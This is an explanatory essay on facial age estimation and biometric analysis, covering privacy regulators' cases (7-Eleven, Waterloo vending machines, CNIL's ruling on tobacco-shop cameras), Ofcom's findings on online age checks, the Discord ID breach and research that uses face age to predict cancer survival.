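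### 7-Eleven's feedback tablets

From June 2020 to August 2021, customers in 700 Australian 7-Eleven shops could fill in a short survey about their visit on a tablet. By March 2021, 7-Eleven had collected about 1.6 million responses. Few customers can have known that the tablet photographed them when they first touched it and again when they finished. Angelene Falk, then Australia's information and privacy commissioner, set out what happened next in *Commissioner initiated investigation into 7-Eleven Stores Pty Ltd* (2021).

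The tablet sent the pictures to a supplier's server, which kept them for seven days. Software turned each face into a faceprint, another name for a face template, and recorded an approximate age and sex. It then compared the faceprint with others from the same tablet over the previous 20 hours. If two were very similar, it flagged the surveys as possible duplicates. 7-Eleven gave the example of a shop worker who posed as a customer and repeatedly praised their own service. The company also wanted to know roughly what kind of customers answered the surveys.

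7-Eleven argued that the faceprints were not personal information because it did not use them to identify, monitor or track anyone. Falk replied that a person is identifiable if a system can distinguish them from everyone else in a group, and that this was the system's purpose. She also rejected the argument that customers had consented by choosing to use a tablet. There was no notice about the camera on or near the tablet. A notice at some entrances said that people who came in agreed to "facial recognition cameras", but customers would probably have taken this to mean security cameras. In its privacy policy, 7-Eleven said it collected biometric information for "identity verification", but that was not why it collected the faceprints.

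Falk accepted that a shop may try to learn what its customers think. The collection still failed her test of necessity, for several reasons:

- The company had made no assessment of the effect on privacy.
- It did not know how many false surveys the system had caught.
- The survey could simply have asked customers for their age range and sex, and whether they had already answered in the last 20 hours.
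- A leak of faceprints could do customers lasting harm.

Asking people whether they had already answered the survey would not have replaced face matching, because a dishonest worker would lie. Falk thought that 7-Eleven could find other ways to discourage its staff from cheating. Asking works much better for age, because customers have little reason to lie about their age in a petrol station survey, and the age range they tick is likely to be more accurate than an estimate from a photograph.

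Falk based her findings on the photographs and faceprints and made no finding about the age estimates, so her decision gives less guidance than the Canadian one on a tablet that only estimates age and keeps no template. She ordered 7-Eleven to destroy the faceprints and never to repeat the practice. The company had already stopped taking pictures after seeing the regulator's provisional findings.

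7-Eleven then repeated the practice by accident. In April 2023 it told the regulator, the OAIC, that the cameras had been running again in 54 shops for about a year and had taken 45,874 pictures of faces. Its supplier had installed new tablets with the function on by default, and neither company had noticed. The supplier has since added a switch that overrides the settings of individual tablets, and a scan that checks every tablet hourly. The regulator closed the case without further action, noting that 7-Eleven had reported itself.

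### Vending machines at the University of Waterloo

In February 2024 a snack machine at the University of Waterloo in Ontario displayed an error message naming a program called "FacialRecognition.App". Students complained, and the university removed all 29 machines. The operator, Adaria Vending Services, claimed that the machines used only motion sensors to detect customers and did not store or process biometric information, according to IAPP's *Ontario university removes vending machines with FRT installed* (2024).

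The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025) contradicts that account. The machines counted people who passed or looked at them, estimated their age and sex, and uploaded the records to a service run by the manufacturer, Invenda. The university argued that the optical sensor's resolution was too low for it to count as a camera. The commissioner found that it worked like one and had captured identifiable faces without the notice that Ontario law requires.

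The university had not known that its machines estimated people's ages. It had signed a contract with Adaria, which got the machines from the confectionery company Mars, which got them from Invenda. The university had not done a privacy impact assessment, and the commissioner blamed its purchasing process for the breach. During the investigation, the university named the wrong company as the supplier of the face detection software, and the commissioner had to issue a corrected report.

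In each of these cases, the organisation in charge of the premises was wrong about what its equipment did. The cases are not a fair sample, because well-run systems attract no investigation. Two came to light through a faulty screen, and the other reached a regulator for other reasons. But they show that an operator can sincerely promise anonymity and be wrong. An inspection of what the device stores and sends would be better evidence than the operator's promise, but shoppers rarely have access to one.

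### From "no personal data" to "legitimate interest"

Westfield, which runs 65 shopping centres in Europe and the United States, is extending a newer kind of system that estimates visitors' age and sex from how they look. *Akceptuję kamery w sklepach. Ale to już przegięcie* (2026), on the Polish site Spider's Web, reported on 3 December that software from the French company Digeiz will analyse security footage in more of Westfield's European malls, with trials in two American malls in the first half of 2027. The software follows each visitor from camera to camera by features such as their clothes, without face recognition. Westfield can then tell which age and sex groups visit which shops, and for how long.

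Westfield's chief executive says the technology has helped raise the average rent increase on new leases from about 10% to 14%. Hallum (2026), in *Unibail-Rodamco-Westfield Rebrands to Westfield Group*, adds that the company is starting a media business to connect shoppers with its tenants.

The Spider's Web writer is critical but sees the commercial case. Anyone renting a shop wants to know how many likely customers walk past, and online shops have had such figures for years. But website visitors can limit the tracking to some extent, while mall visitors have no obvious way to do so.

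In its March 2024 privacy policy, Westfield's Warsaw mall describes extracting the colours and shapes of visitors' clothes and keeping that data for up to 24 hours. It is not clear whether the cameras also estimate age. Management receives only anonymous totals, but the mall does not deny that it processes personal data. It relies on legitimate interests, a lawful basis that does not require consent. It also tells visitors that they cannot object, because the purpose is statistical and an opt-out would be hard to build.

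The mall no longer claims, as Cadillac Fairview did, that it collects no personal data. It argues instead that it may process the data without asking. This is a more honest position, since software that follows one woman from the pharmacy to the shoe shop has singled her out, even if only for an afternoon. It also gives the mall more obligations. Under the GDPR, people have a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. National law can limit that right for statistics, and the mall may be relying on such a limit. The difficulty of building an opt-out is a weak reason on its own for refusing objections, because the mall chose a system without one.

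Opt-in consent, which the Canadian commissioners demanded, would be almost impossible to get with ceiling cameras, because they have no screen on which to ask, as a directory or tablet does. The people who agreed would also be an unusual sample, which would skew the statistics. Requiring opt-in consent would therefore amount to banning networks of ceiling cameras. Regulators who do not want to go that far have to decide whether the landlord's interest outweighs the visitors', and whether a plain headcount would do. The French regulator rejected age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops, which suggests that such a system can be judged disproportionate even if it identifies nobody.

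### Meta's analysis of uploaded photographs

Social networks can estimate ages from pictures that users have already posted. On 5 May 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that its software would scan photos and videos for visual clues that an account holder is under its minimum age of 13. The software combines these clues with text, such as mentions of birthdays or school grades. If Meta concludes that an account may belong to a child under 13, it deactivates the account and deletes it unless the holder proves their age. Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) limits the visual analysis to "select countries" without naming them. PPC Land names the EU, Brazil and the United States, but Meta's post lists those places for a different measure, which moves suspected teenagers into restricted accounts.

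Meta's original announcement gave "height or bone structure" as examples of the clues its software uses. Biometric Update objected that Meta was criticising age checks for collecting biometric data while collecting it itself. On 31 July Meta corrected the post, removing the reference to bones. It now states that the software "does not use biometric data", makes no "facial fingerprints" and recognises only general visual patterns. Meta presented this as a clarification and announced no change to the software. The wording matters because the label "biometric" can bring stricter legal duties.

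The anonymity defence does not fit Meta's case. Meta may not identify the person in a picture, but it knows whose account the picture is in and can close that account because of what the software finds. Cadillac Fairview's estimates had no known consequences for any shopper, but a mistaken estimate by Meta could cause someone to lose years of messages and photographs.

The person in a picture is also not always the account holder. eWEEK's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* (2026) raises this problem and reports that 54% of Australian children aged 8 to 12 who used social media did so through a parent's or carer's account. If the smoker posts pictures of her daughter's eleventh birthday, the software will find a child's face and a birthday cake on a 45-year-old woman's account. Meta says it weighs the pictures together with other clues, which should prevent many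 such mistakes, but it published no accuracy figures with the announcement.

Outsiders cannot judge how many adults a system will lock out unless they know its error rates. Suppose that 20,000 of a million accounts belong to children under 13, and that the software finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 16,000 children's accounts and 19,600 others, so more than half of the people asked to prove their age would be 13 or older. If it wrongly flagged only 0.2%, that share would fall to about one in nine. These numbers are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever a system searches a large population for a small group.

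### Whether a protective purpose changes the consent argument

Consent makes little sense for a check meant to catch people who lie about their age. A ten-year-old who has typed in a false birthday will not agree to a scan that would expose it. Ceiling cameras have a similar practical problem, but the landlord only loses some statistics when someone refuses, whereas a child who refuses Meta's check loses the protection it is meant to give. Instead of consent, a platform can rely on a legal duty or on legitimate interests, including the child's.

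Meta can also argue that it already holds the photographs, so it asks nobody for anything new. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, warns that age checks make people hand over sensitive information that can leak (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*). This warning applies more strongly to passports and selfies than to pictures already on Meta's servers.

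But users posted those pictures to show their friends, and many of the people in them have no account and have agreed to nothing. To find a small number of children, the software has to examine pictures of many adults. Protecting children can justify doing this without permission, but the company must still tell people about it and show that it is necessary. Whether it is necessary depends on how well the software protects children, so the missing accuracy figures are a serious weakness in Meta's case.

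Meta itself wants the law to make app stores check ages once and pass the result to every app, which it calls the more "privacy-preserving" approach. If Meta is right, there is in principle a less intrusive method than scanning photographs. Meta would answer that it cannot force Apple or Google to do the checking. Both companies oppose the idea, and Google objects that it would miss desktop computers and devices that families share.

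In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by 48 US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young people. According to Ortutay, the terms include regular outside audits of Meta's age checks and targets for false positives, meaning minors whom it takes for adults. The audits could provide the missing evidence of accuracy, but the targets give Meta a reason to flag more accounts as minors', including more that belong to adults. Whenever Meta removes a child under 13, it must also check the ages of the child's friends.

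Mistakes do less harm when the estimate only switches off personalised advertising, so the case for asking first is weaker. Google has done this in the United States since July 2025 for accounts its software classifies as belonging to under-18s, PPC Land reports, though it infers age from signals such as search history, not from photographs. An adult whom Google mistakes for a teenager sees less relevant adverts and can correct the mistake with an identity document or a selfie. A critic could reply that a company worried about profiling children could stop profiling everyone, and would then not need to estimate anybody's age.

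The same estimates also have a commercial use, because a system that identifies children also identifies probable adults. Reddit says it never passes a verified age to advertisers. At Roblox, a gaming platform that estimates age from video selfies before it lets players chat, age checks have made data about the adult audience available to advertisers, according to PPC Land. A platform that sells what it learned while protecting children has the same commercial motive as the mall owner, and protecting them no longer explains why it did not ask.

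## Age checks in shops and online

Meta examines photographs without asking anyone, but in most online age checks the user first agrees to take part. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) describes these checks in the most detail, because the UK regulator used its legal powers to question 19 pornography sites, nine social media services and four dating services. Users of these 32 services completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The services were not a representative sample, and Ofcom withheld most of their names.

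### An online check, step by step

A visitor to a pornography site that checks ages sees a blank page or blurred pictures, with a request to show that they are an adult. The 19 sites that Ofcom questioned offered an average of three ways to do this, and facial age estimation accounted for 68% of the checks completed. All but one of the sites relied entirely on outside suppliers, so a visitor who chooses facial age estimation usually takes a selfie on a second company's page, after letting it use their phone's camera. Of the 29 services that estimated ages from faces, 25 said they also used liveness detection.

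The supplier receives the user's picture, and usually knows which site the user came from because it has to return the answer there. Some services told Ofcom that the personal data is deleted at once. One pornography site said its supplier keeps faces and identity documents for up to an hour. One social media service said it generally stores the data for 72 hours and never for more than 30 days, and another said it had cut its storage of photographs from seven days to three. Suppliers do not always follow the rules, and Spain's data protection regulator has fined one of them, Yoti.

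The site learns much less than the supplier. Several pornography sites said they receive only a pass or a fail, so this one would not see the smoker's selfie, her name or the estimate of 52. Most services save the result with the user's account and do not repeat the check. The arrangement protects her less well from the supplier, which would have a record of which pornography site she uses if it kept her selfie with the site's name.

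A 19-year-old whom the software estimates to be 20 fails the check if the challenge age is 21, the most common setting among the services that used one. The failed check does not distinguish him from a 14-year-old who also failed. He can choose another method or try again, though some services limit the number of attempts. On average, 58% of the people who completed a check passed it. Ofcom could not tell how many of the others were children, or how many adults later got in by another method.

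Appeals are the weakest part of the process. Fifteen services described some form of customer support or manual review, and two only let users repeat the same method. Only six gave Ofcom figures on how many appeals succeeded, and an operator without such figures does not know how many adults it wrongly shuts out.

On social media, the check usually comes later, if at all. Five of the nine services asked for proof of age only when a user tried to open something reserved for adults. The other four inferred age from behaviour and asked for a face scan or a document when they were unsure. Ofcom compared the number of accounts these four treated as children's with its own estimate of how many children used them. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which suggests that those services missed many children, although Ofcom's estimates also included people who browse without an account.

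### The laws behind the checks

The UK's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to use "highly effective" age assurance since January 2025. Since July 2025 it has also required this of other services that allow pornography or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to POST. By July 2026 Ofcom had fined seven providers, the largest £1.35 million. It had also investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, 73% of which had added checks or blocked British visitors. The ten most popular pornography sites in the UK now check ages, as do 64 of the top 100.

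Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of that month, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, an announcement by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. France has lifted the suspension of its age-check law for pornography sites, Biometric Update reports. Turkey announced that from 1 November 2026 it would close social media to under-15s and check ages through e-Devlet, the state's online portal, a method that needs no age estimate.

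The UK plans to go further in March 2027 by barring under-16s from ten of the biggest platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat, according to Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026). To keep them out, a platform has to establish that its other users are 16 or older, so many adults will also face a check. Platforms may be able to infer some adults' ages from their past activity.

Face estimates are a poor fit for an age limit of 16. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) lists four acceptable methods: photo ID, bank checks, digital identity services and facial age estimation. Ofcom suggests that platforms back up the face estimate with a second method. If errors averaged 2.5 years and followed a normal curve, a pass mark of 19 would fail about five in six 16-year-olds, who have just become old enough under the law. About 150,000 people aged 16 and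 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence, according to *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), from the website VPNLab. Many of them would have to get one to use Instagram.

### Cameras in French tobacco shops

French tobacconists tried to automate the same judgement at the counter. A camera estimated whether the customer was above the legal age, and a green or red light told the seller. A report carried by the news aggregator Ground News put the number of shops testing the cameras at about a thousand. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, consulted the parties in spring 2025, as the Polish regulator noted in UODO's *CNIL rozpoczyna proces konsultacji ws. kamer „rozszerzonych” do sprawdzania wieku* (2025). It rejected the cameras on 11 July, and its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

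1. A shop may process people's faces only if this is necessary for its aim and proportionate to it.
2. A tobacconist must ask customers for proof of age anyway.
3. The camera can only estimate age and may be wrong, so a green light does not discharge that duty.
4. The scan is therefore unnecessary.
5. The camera scans everyone who comes into view, and they have no practical way to object.
6. The scan is therefore also disproportionate.

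Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, and ActuIA, a French AI news site, both highlight CNIL's point that the devices estimate age without certainty. According to aivancity's *Technology Under Scrutiny*, CNIL also feared that such cameras would make surveillance normal in local shops, and it noted that customers cannot tell whether a device analyses their faces on the spot or sends the images elsewhere.

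The retailers mainly argued, as Cadillac Fairview had, that the cameras record no image and identify nobody, but this does not show that the shop needs the scan.

They have a stronger reply to the claim that the seller must ask for proof anyway. In practice, sellers look at each customer and decide whom to ask, and a tobacconist is unlikely to ask a man of 70 for his passport. The camera would help the seller decide, but it would not replace the document. A red light could also make it easier to refuse a regular customer's son, because the seller can blame the machine. On this view, CNIL should have compared the camera with a busy seller's guess instead of a perfect check of everyone's papers.

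Whether the reply succeeds depends on how often sellers misjudge customers, and few public figures exist on that. Shops could collect some by sending in young adult testers, with the light on in some shops and off in others, and counting how often sellers ask for proof of age. They would also need to check whether a green light makes sellers less careful, since a tobacconist who would have asked a tall 16-year-old for ID might not if the light has just turned green.

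Some of CNIL's objections would also be easier for a shop to meet than others. If a camera stayed off until a customer pressed a button, it would scan nobody else and people could refuse. But the seller would still have to ask for proof of age, so CNIL's objection that the cameras are unnecessary would stand unless French law changed.

The National Committee Against Smoking also opposed the cameras, arguing in *"Augmented" cameras in tobacco shops* (2025) that they raise serious questions about the law and customers' rights. Biometric Update accused the committee of misunderstanding the technology and disputed its statement that CNIL classes age estimation as processing sensitive data. That disagreement does not affect CNIL's conclusion, because the tests of necessity and proportionality apply to all personal data.

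### Checks that the user starts

Eleven days before CNIL's announcement, the tobacco company Philip Morris changed its privacy policy to allow AI analysis of a user's face in an app or on a website. The check could take place when someone signs up or asks for product information (Vidonne, 2025, *Philip Morris introduces AI facial analysis for age verification*). The aim is the same as in the tobacco shop, but the app scans only the person who opens it, who can see the check taking place and close the app.

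The case that checks are necessary is also stronger online. A shop assistant can see the customer and ask for a document, but a website has only what the visitor types. Ofcom does not accept a typed date of birth as effective, but it does accept a face estimate with suitable safeguards. A pass can therefore satisfy the British website's legal duty, whereas a green light did not change what the tobacconist had to do. For this reason, one can agree with CNIL about tobacco shops and still accept selfie checks on pornography sites.

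However, the smoker has not necessarily given free consent by starting the check. She can take the selfie, use another method or leave, but if she leaves, every other site that obeys the law will also ask for proof. Refusing therefore means losing access to something she is legally entitled to see, which makes it doubtful that her consent is free in the GDPR's sense.

A site with a legal duty to check ages can rely on that duty, so it does not need a customer's consent for the check. An "I agree" button misleads her, because the check does not depend on her agreement. Having to pay for goods does not make a purchase involuntary, but data protection law does not treat personal data as a currency. A company may not simply make its service depend on consent to processing that the service does not need. The law should protect the customer by limiting what the site and its supplier may do with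 her picture, whether or not she presses the button.

Consent still matters for any use of the image beyond the age check. If the supplier wants to keep a customer's selfie to train its software, the customer should be able to refuse and still get in. Olay's Skin Advisor did not meet this standard in 2021.

Users can also have a free choice of method when the age check itself is compulsory, but five of the 32 services offered only one method. Three of the four dating services showed most users only a face scan, and kept photo ID for appeals and other special cases. Those users could not use the service unless they let an unfamiliar company's software analyse their face.

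### What each method reveals and whom it excludes

Ofcom lists seven methods that can be highly effective at confirming that someone is an adult. They disclose different information about the person, and each excludes some people.

| Method | What it reveals | Who may be unable to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Facial age estimation | The face, to the supplier | Adults who look younger than the challenge age |
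| Photo ID matching | Name, date of birth, document details and face | People without a passport or driving licence |
| Bank check | Where the user banks, and that the bank's records show an adult | People without a suitable bank account |
| Credit card | Card details | Adults without a credit card |
| Mobile operator | Phone number | People whose phone contract is in someone else's name |
| Email | An address, which the supplier looks up in other companies' records | People who have used the address for little else |
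| Digital identity service | A full identity once, and afterwards only proof of age | People without the documents needed to sign up |

Face estimation is the only one of these methods that does not start from a name, an account or a document. This is the strongest privacy argument for it, and it also takes the least effort from the user. Ofcom's survey of people who use online pornography found that they were more comfortable with estimates from a face or an email address than with verification, and eight in ten disliked giving credit card details. Email checks are less anonymous than they look. One service said that its supplier draws on records from banks, mortgage lenders and utility companies, so the user avoids giving a picture of her face but has these records searched instead.

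People also choose whatever is easiest. One pornography provider offered five methods without a face scan, and its visitors used email for 55% of checks and their mobile operator for 24%.

Digital identity services, including phone wallets, seem the best option in theory because a company verifies the user's identity once and then confirms to each website that she is over 18. But the first use takes as much effort as any other document check, so the benefit comes only on later visits. Twelve of the 19 pornography sites offered such a service, but these services accounted for 2% of their checks. One provider dropped the option after a week because people gave up during the long sign-up.

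#### Processing on the user's own device

Two social media services told Ofcom that the user's phone estimates the age and sends no picture of the face to a server. The service receives only the result, the time and the method used. The supplier therefore has no store of faces for a thief to steal, which makes face estimation the least revealing method in the table.

Processing on the device does not make the estimate more accurate. Users still have to trust the claim about what the app sends because they cannot see it, just as French shoppers cannot see what the camera does. Even a large company may be unable to check. One social media service built its own system partly because it could not have verified outside suppliers' promises. Adults who fail the estimate usually still have to send a document to someone's server.

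### Adults who fail, and the Discord breach

Adults who wrongly fail a face estimate often have to send a passport or driving licence instead. Documents therefore still accumulate, even though the method is meant to avoid collecting them, and a higher challenge age increases their number.

In 2025 attackers got hold of such a collection through 5CA, an outside company that handled customer support for Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Windows Central's *Hackers infiltrate Discord's ID checks, and it's bad news*, citing the BBC, reports that the breach began on 20 September and lasted 58 hours. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says the attackers wanted a ransom. 5CA used photographs of identity documents to review appeals about age, and those of about 70,000 users worldwide may have been exposed. The attackers may also have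 obtained names, email addresses, the last four digits of credit cards and messages to support staff.

The figure of 70,000 is Discord's own count of the people who may be affected, not of the pictures the attackers took. Discord had first spoken of "a small number" of identity pictures. Claims on social media put the number stolen at more than two million, which Discord's spokesperson rejected, according to The Express Tribune's *Discord notifies 70,000 users after third-party data breach exposes government ID images* (2025). Outside observers also suspected that the true number was higher, according to Cyber Daily's *Discord updates breach disclosure, government IDs of tens of thousands compromised* (2025), but no independent count has settled the matter.

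The cause is also in dispute. Discord blamed its supplier 5CA, which denied that its systems had been hacked or that it handled identity documents for Discord, but conceded that human error might have played a part.

Discord says the attackers got into the help desk, not the software that estimates ages. Fortune (2026) describes the victims as people who had complied with Discord's age verification, but Discord's statement says the supplier held the pictures for appeals, which would make the victims people who had disputed a decision about their age. The Age Verification Providers Association, the suppliers' trade body, told Ofcom that the customer-service system in one well-publicised breach was not designed for sensitive data, and that collecting less of it would have limited the damage. The association has an interest in distinguishing its members from a careless help desk, but the distinction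 is fair.

An operator could reduce the problem by offering a second method that needs no document, such as a bank check, before asking for a passport. It could also send appeals to the supplier that already deletes documents within an hour, instead of handling them through ordinary support messages. Neither change would help an adult who looks 17 and has no bank account or credit card.

In its plans for 2026, Discord expects to identify most adults automatically from the age of their accounts, their devices and their activity. The rest can scan their face, upload an identity document to a supplier, or accept the restricted settings meant for teenagers. *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*, a critical post, argues that the new policy reinforces old fears about surveillance and censorship. Fortune reports that one test with a small number of users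 let another supplier keep their information for up to seven days. But the critics overlook that adults who refuse both the scan and the upload can still talk to friends, so refusing limits them less than it would on a site that blocks anyone who doesn't verify their age.

### Whether the checks protect children

Supporters of online age checks compare websites to shops. No shop would sell a pornographic magazine to a 12-year-old because he had ticked a box saying he was 18, but for years websites accepted a ticked box as proof of age. Checks also help children who come across pornography by accident, because they see a blank page instead of a video. The median cost among the services Ofcom questioned was about six pence per check, which is hard to call expensive for a large company.

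Ofcom's best evidence comes from software that recorded which sites 701 children aged 8 to 14 visited during 28 days. About 8% of them opened a pornography site, and half of this group opened only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, probably because the children reached an age check and left. Among five children who had also taken part in a similar study before the duties took effect, visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8.

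Five children is a very small number, and Pornhub stopped accepting new British accounts in February 2026, before the study ended. The same records also show that almost half of the 257 pornography sites the children visited had no age check. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the earlier study and 25 different sites in the later one. The checks seem to work on sites that have them, but children can find the others through a search engine. When Ofcom searched for general pornographic terms in May 2026, a third of the results on Google's first page led to sites without protection.

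The study also left out the teenagers whose ages face estimation is most likely to misjudge. Among 15- to 17-year-olds, 12% used at least one of the three most popular dating apps in December 2025, the same share as in May, before the checks began. These figures come from a small panel, but several of the dating services Ofcom questioned had no challenge age at the time, and two had no liveness detection. They have since begun to add both.

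Evidence from social media is weaker still. Before the duties took effect, 70% of children aged 11 to 17 in Ofcom's surveys remembered seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, and 73% did so afterwards. The share who had seen something that upset them fell from 29% to 24%. Age checks are only one influence on these figures, because a service that has identified a user as 13 must still find and hide the harmful posts.

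In Australia, the proportion of under-16s with a social media account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1% three months after the law took effect, according to eSafety's early evaluation. This is a smaller change than the removal of 4.7 million accounts suggests, partly because a child can hold several accounts or open a new one. In March, the regulator found that a substantial proportion of under-16s still kept accounts, made new ones or passed the platforms' checks, and it began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (eSafety, 2026). The fall of ten percentage points is still a real effect, and supporters can argue that it should grow as enforcement improves.

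Determined children can get round every kind of age check, and Ofcom does not claim otherwise. In its survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round a check, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. The true share is probably higher, because children may be reluctant to admit it. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, compares the planned ban on social media with the alcohol laws, which have not ended under-age drinking. The comparison is reasonable if the aim is to reduce children's exposure, but it is less persuasive as a reason to check tens of millions of adults, because pubs ask for proof of age only from customers who look young.

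### The effect on adults' lawful speech

Adults have a legal right to read and watch most of the material behind age checks. POST warns that intrusive or badly designed checks may deter them, and some evidence suggests this is happening. Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites in the UK fell by roughly a third after July 2025. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they had cut down on pornography since then.

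Not all of the fall in visits is lost speech, because some of the missing visitors were children, whom the law is meant to keep out. Some adults may prove their age on one site and give up the others, and the figures miss some people who still visit. Supporters of the law may also welcome adults watching less pornography, but a government that wants this should argue for it openly, since the Online Safety Act's stated purpose here is to protect children.

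Fear for personal data explains part of the loss. Ofcom surveyed people who had stopped using online pornography because they worried about proving their age. Of these, 76% did not want to share personal information with pornography sites and 71% did not trust the companies that check ages. A member of another Ofcom panel said, "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". Many of them could have passed with a selfie that the supplier deletes at once, so clearer explanations might bring some back, although their caution was reasonable after the Discord breach.

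Other adults moved to sites that ignore the law. Ofcom followed traffic to 17 pornography sites without age checks and found that ten gained visitors, with one growing from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000. Research in American states with similar laws found the same shift. These sites may be worse for adults as well as children, since a company that ignores its duty to check ages may also ignore its duties on pirated or illegal material.

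The loss extends beyond pornography. A small forum where adults discuss sex or self-harm frankly may need an age check, a supplier and an appeals process. Small services and civil society groups told Ofcom that such costs had led some operators to leave the market or block British users. Ten of the hundred most popular pornography sites in the UK already block all visitors from the UK, including adults who could prove their age.

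## Reading health from how old a face looks

If an age check estimates that a 45-year-old is 52, the seven-year gap is an error, but to a doctor it may be a clue to the person's health. Doctors often start an examination with the "eyeball test", a quick judgement of whether a patient looks older or younger than their years, and it can influence treatment, according to The Star's *AI tool uses selfies to predict biological age and cancer survival* (2025). Researchers who study face age want to quantify that judgement. If people who look older than they are tend to die sooner, the gap between apparent and actual age contains information about health.

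### Evidence from human observers

The idea of judging health from how old a face looks predates the software. In 2009 Kaare Christensen and colleagues published a study of Danish twins. Twins make a good test because they share a birthday and usually an upbringing, so if the older-looking twin tends to die first, their dates of birth cannot be the reason. According to *Intimate Partner Violence and Lower Relationship Quality*, a later study that also used facial age, comparing twins who looked different ages showed that facial age predicts death beyond what other measures of health predict. Christensen (2023), in *Biodemography of Aging*, calls the age that untrained people guess from a photograph a strong biomarker, meaning a measurable sign of how far the body has aged.

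In Tokyo, five geriatricians and five psychologists guessed the ages of 124 hospital patients with suspected cognitive decline. *Cognitive function has a stronger correlation with perceived age* reports that the averaged guesses were very consistent. Among women, they correlated more strongly with scores on a test of mental ability than real age did. They had no clear advantage over real age in tracking depression or the ability to do everyday tasks.

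Some features that make a face look older have no obvious link with survival. *Why Some Women Look Young for Their Age*, a study of Danish twins and British women, found that perceived age varied with skin, hair and lip height.

### What FaceAge found

Bontempi and colleagues trained FaceAge only on people they presumed healthy, then tested it on three groups of cancer patients. One group was 4,906 patients in Maastricht with many kinds of cancer that had not spread. The other two were in Boston: 573 patients with chest cancers, and 717 patients whose cancer had spread and who were candidates for palliative treatment, which aims to relieve symptoms, not to cure.

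The main results are hazard ratios, which compare death rates. A ratio of 1.15 means that one group's death rate is 15% higher than the other's at any given time. For every additional ten years of face age, the death rate was 15% higher in the Maastricht and chest cancer groups and 12% higher in the palliative group. These figures allow for age, sex and type of tumour in Maastricht, and for factors including how active the patients were in Boston.

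Patients' actual age explained most of the difference in death rates between those who looked older and those who looked younger. Before adjustment, Maastricht patients who looked over 85 died at nearly three times the rate of those who looked 65 or younger. After adjustment, the ratio was about 1.5, and patients who looked between 65 and 75 did no worse than the youngest-looking group.

In both Boston groups, face age predicted survival after adjustment and chronological age did not, but the difference between the two measures is smaller than this suggests. Among the chest cancer patients, the ratio per decade was 1.15 for face age and 1.08 for chronological age, and the margins of error overlap widely.

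For comparison with the 4.79-year gap among cancer patients, Bontempi and colleagues also ran the model on Boston patients with benign or precancerous conditions. Those patients looked a median of 3.41 years older than they were, compared with 4.55 for the cancer patients. For benign conditions alone, the gap was 1.95 years. Cancer may therefore account for only one to three of the nearly five years. The rest could come from other illnesses, or from comparing clinic photographs with pictures of actors and politicians.

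#### What it added to doctors' predictions

Eight doctors and two researchers without clinical training looked at photographs of 100 palliative patients and predicted who would be alive six months later. The team scored the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a patient who died received a higher risk rating than one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

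| Information given to the doctors | AUC |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 0.61 |
| Photograph and medical chart | 0.74 |
| Photograph, chart and the FaceAge risk model | 0.80 |
| The risk model on its own, without a doctor | 0.81 |

The rise from 0.74 to 0.80 cannot all be credited to face age, because the risk model also contained the diagnosis, the number of hospital admissions, the sites to which the cancer had spread and other facts from the chart. A formula that weighed those facts consistently might have helped the doctors even without face age.

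Bontempi and colleagues isolated the effect of the face better in another experiment, where they replaced chronological age with face age in an existing formula for life expectancy in palliative care. The formula then separated patients by risk slightly better. Median survival fell from about 88 days to 77 in the highest-risk group and rose from 1.9 years to 2.2 in the lowest-risk group.

The best argument for a score may be how much doctors differ in predicting survival. Patients whom the best senior doctor expected to die within six months lived a median of 4.8 months, compared with 13.2 months for the others. The survival difference between the worst senior doctor's two groups could have been due to chance.

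### Later studies and newer models

The same Boston group has since published several more studies, two of them much larger. Lee, Haugg and colleagues (2025), in *FaceAge as a biomarker for prognosis and treatment stratification*, ran the original model on patients aged 60 or over across 28 types of cancer, and 65% looked older than they were. *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy* covers patients with early lung cancer. Haugg, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models for Health Recognition Using Face Photographs (FAHR-Face)*, built a new model.

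| Study | Patients | Comparison | Death rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 24,556 | Looking at least 10 years older, against everyone else | 26% higher |
| Haugg and colleagues | 38,211 | Each 10 years of gap between face and real age | 14% higher |
| *Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy* | 670 | Each 10 years of face age | 39% higher |

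These studies all found that people who look older tend to die sooner, but the studies are not independent. One team wrote all of them, and the Boston patients probably overlap heavily, since each study covers patients treated from 2008 or 2009 to 2023. The outside test of the new model used 4,892 patients from the same Maastricht clinic that supplied 4,906 to the first study.

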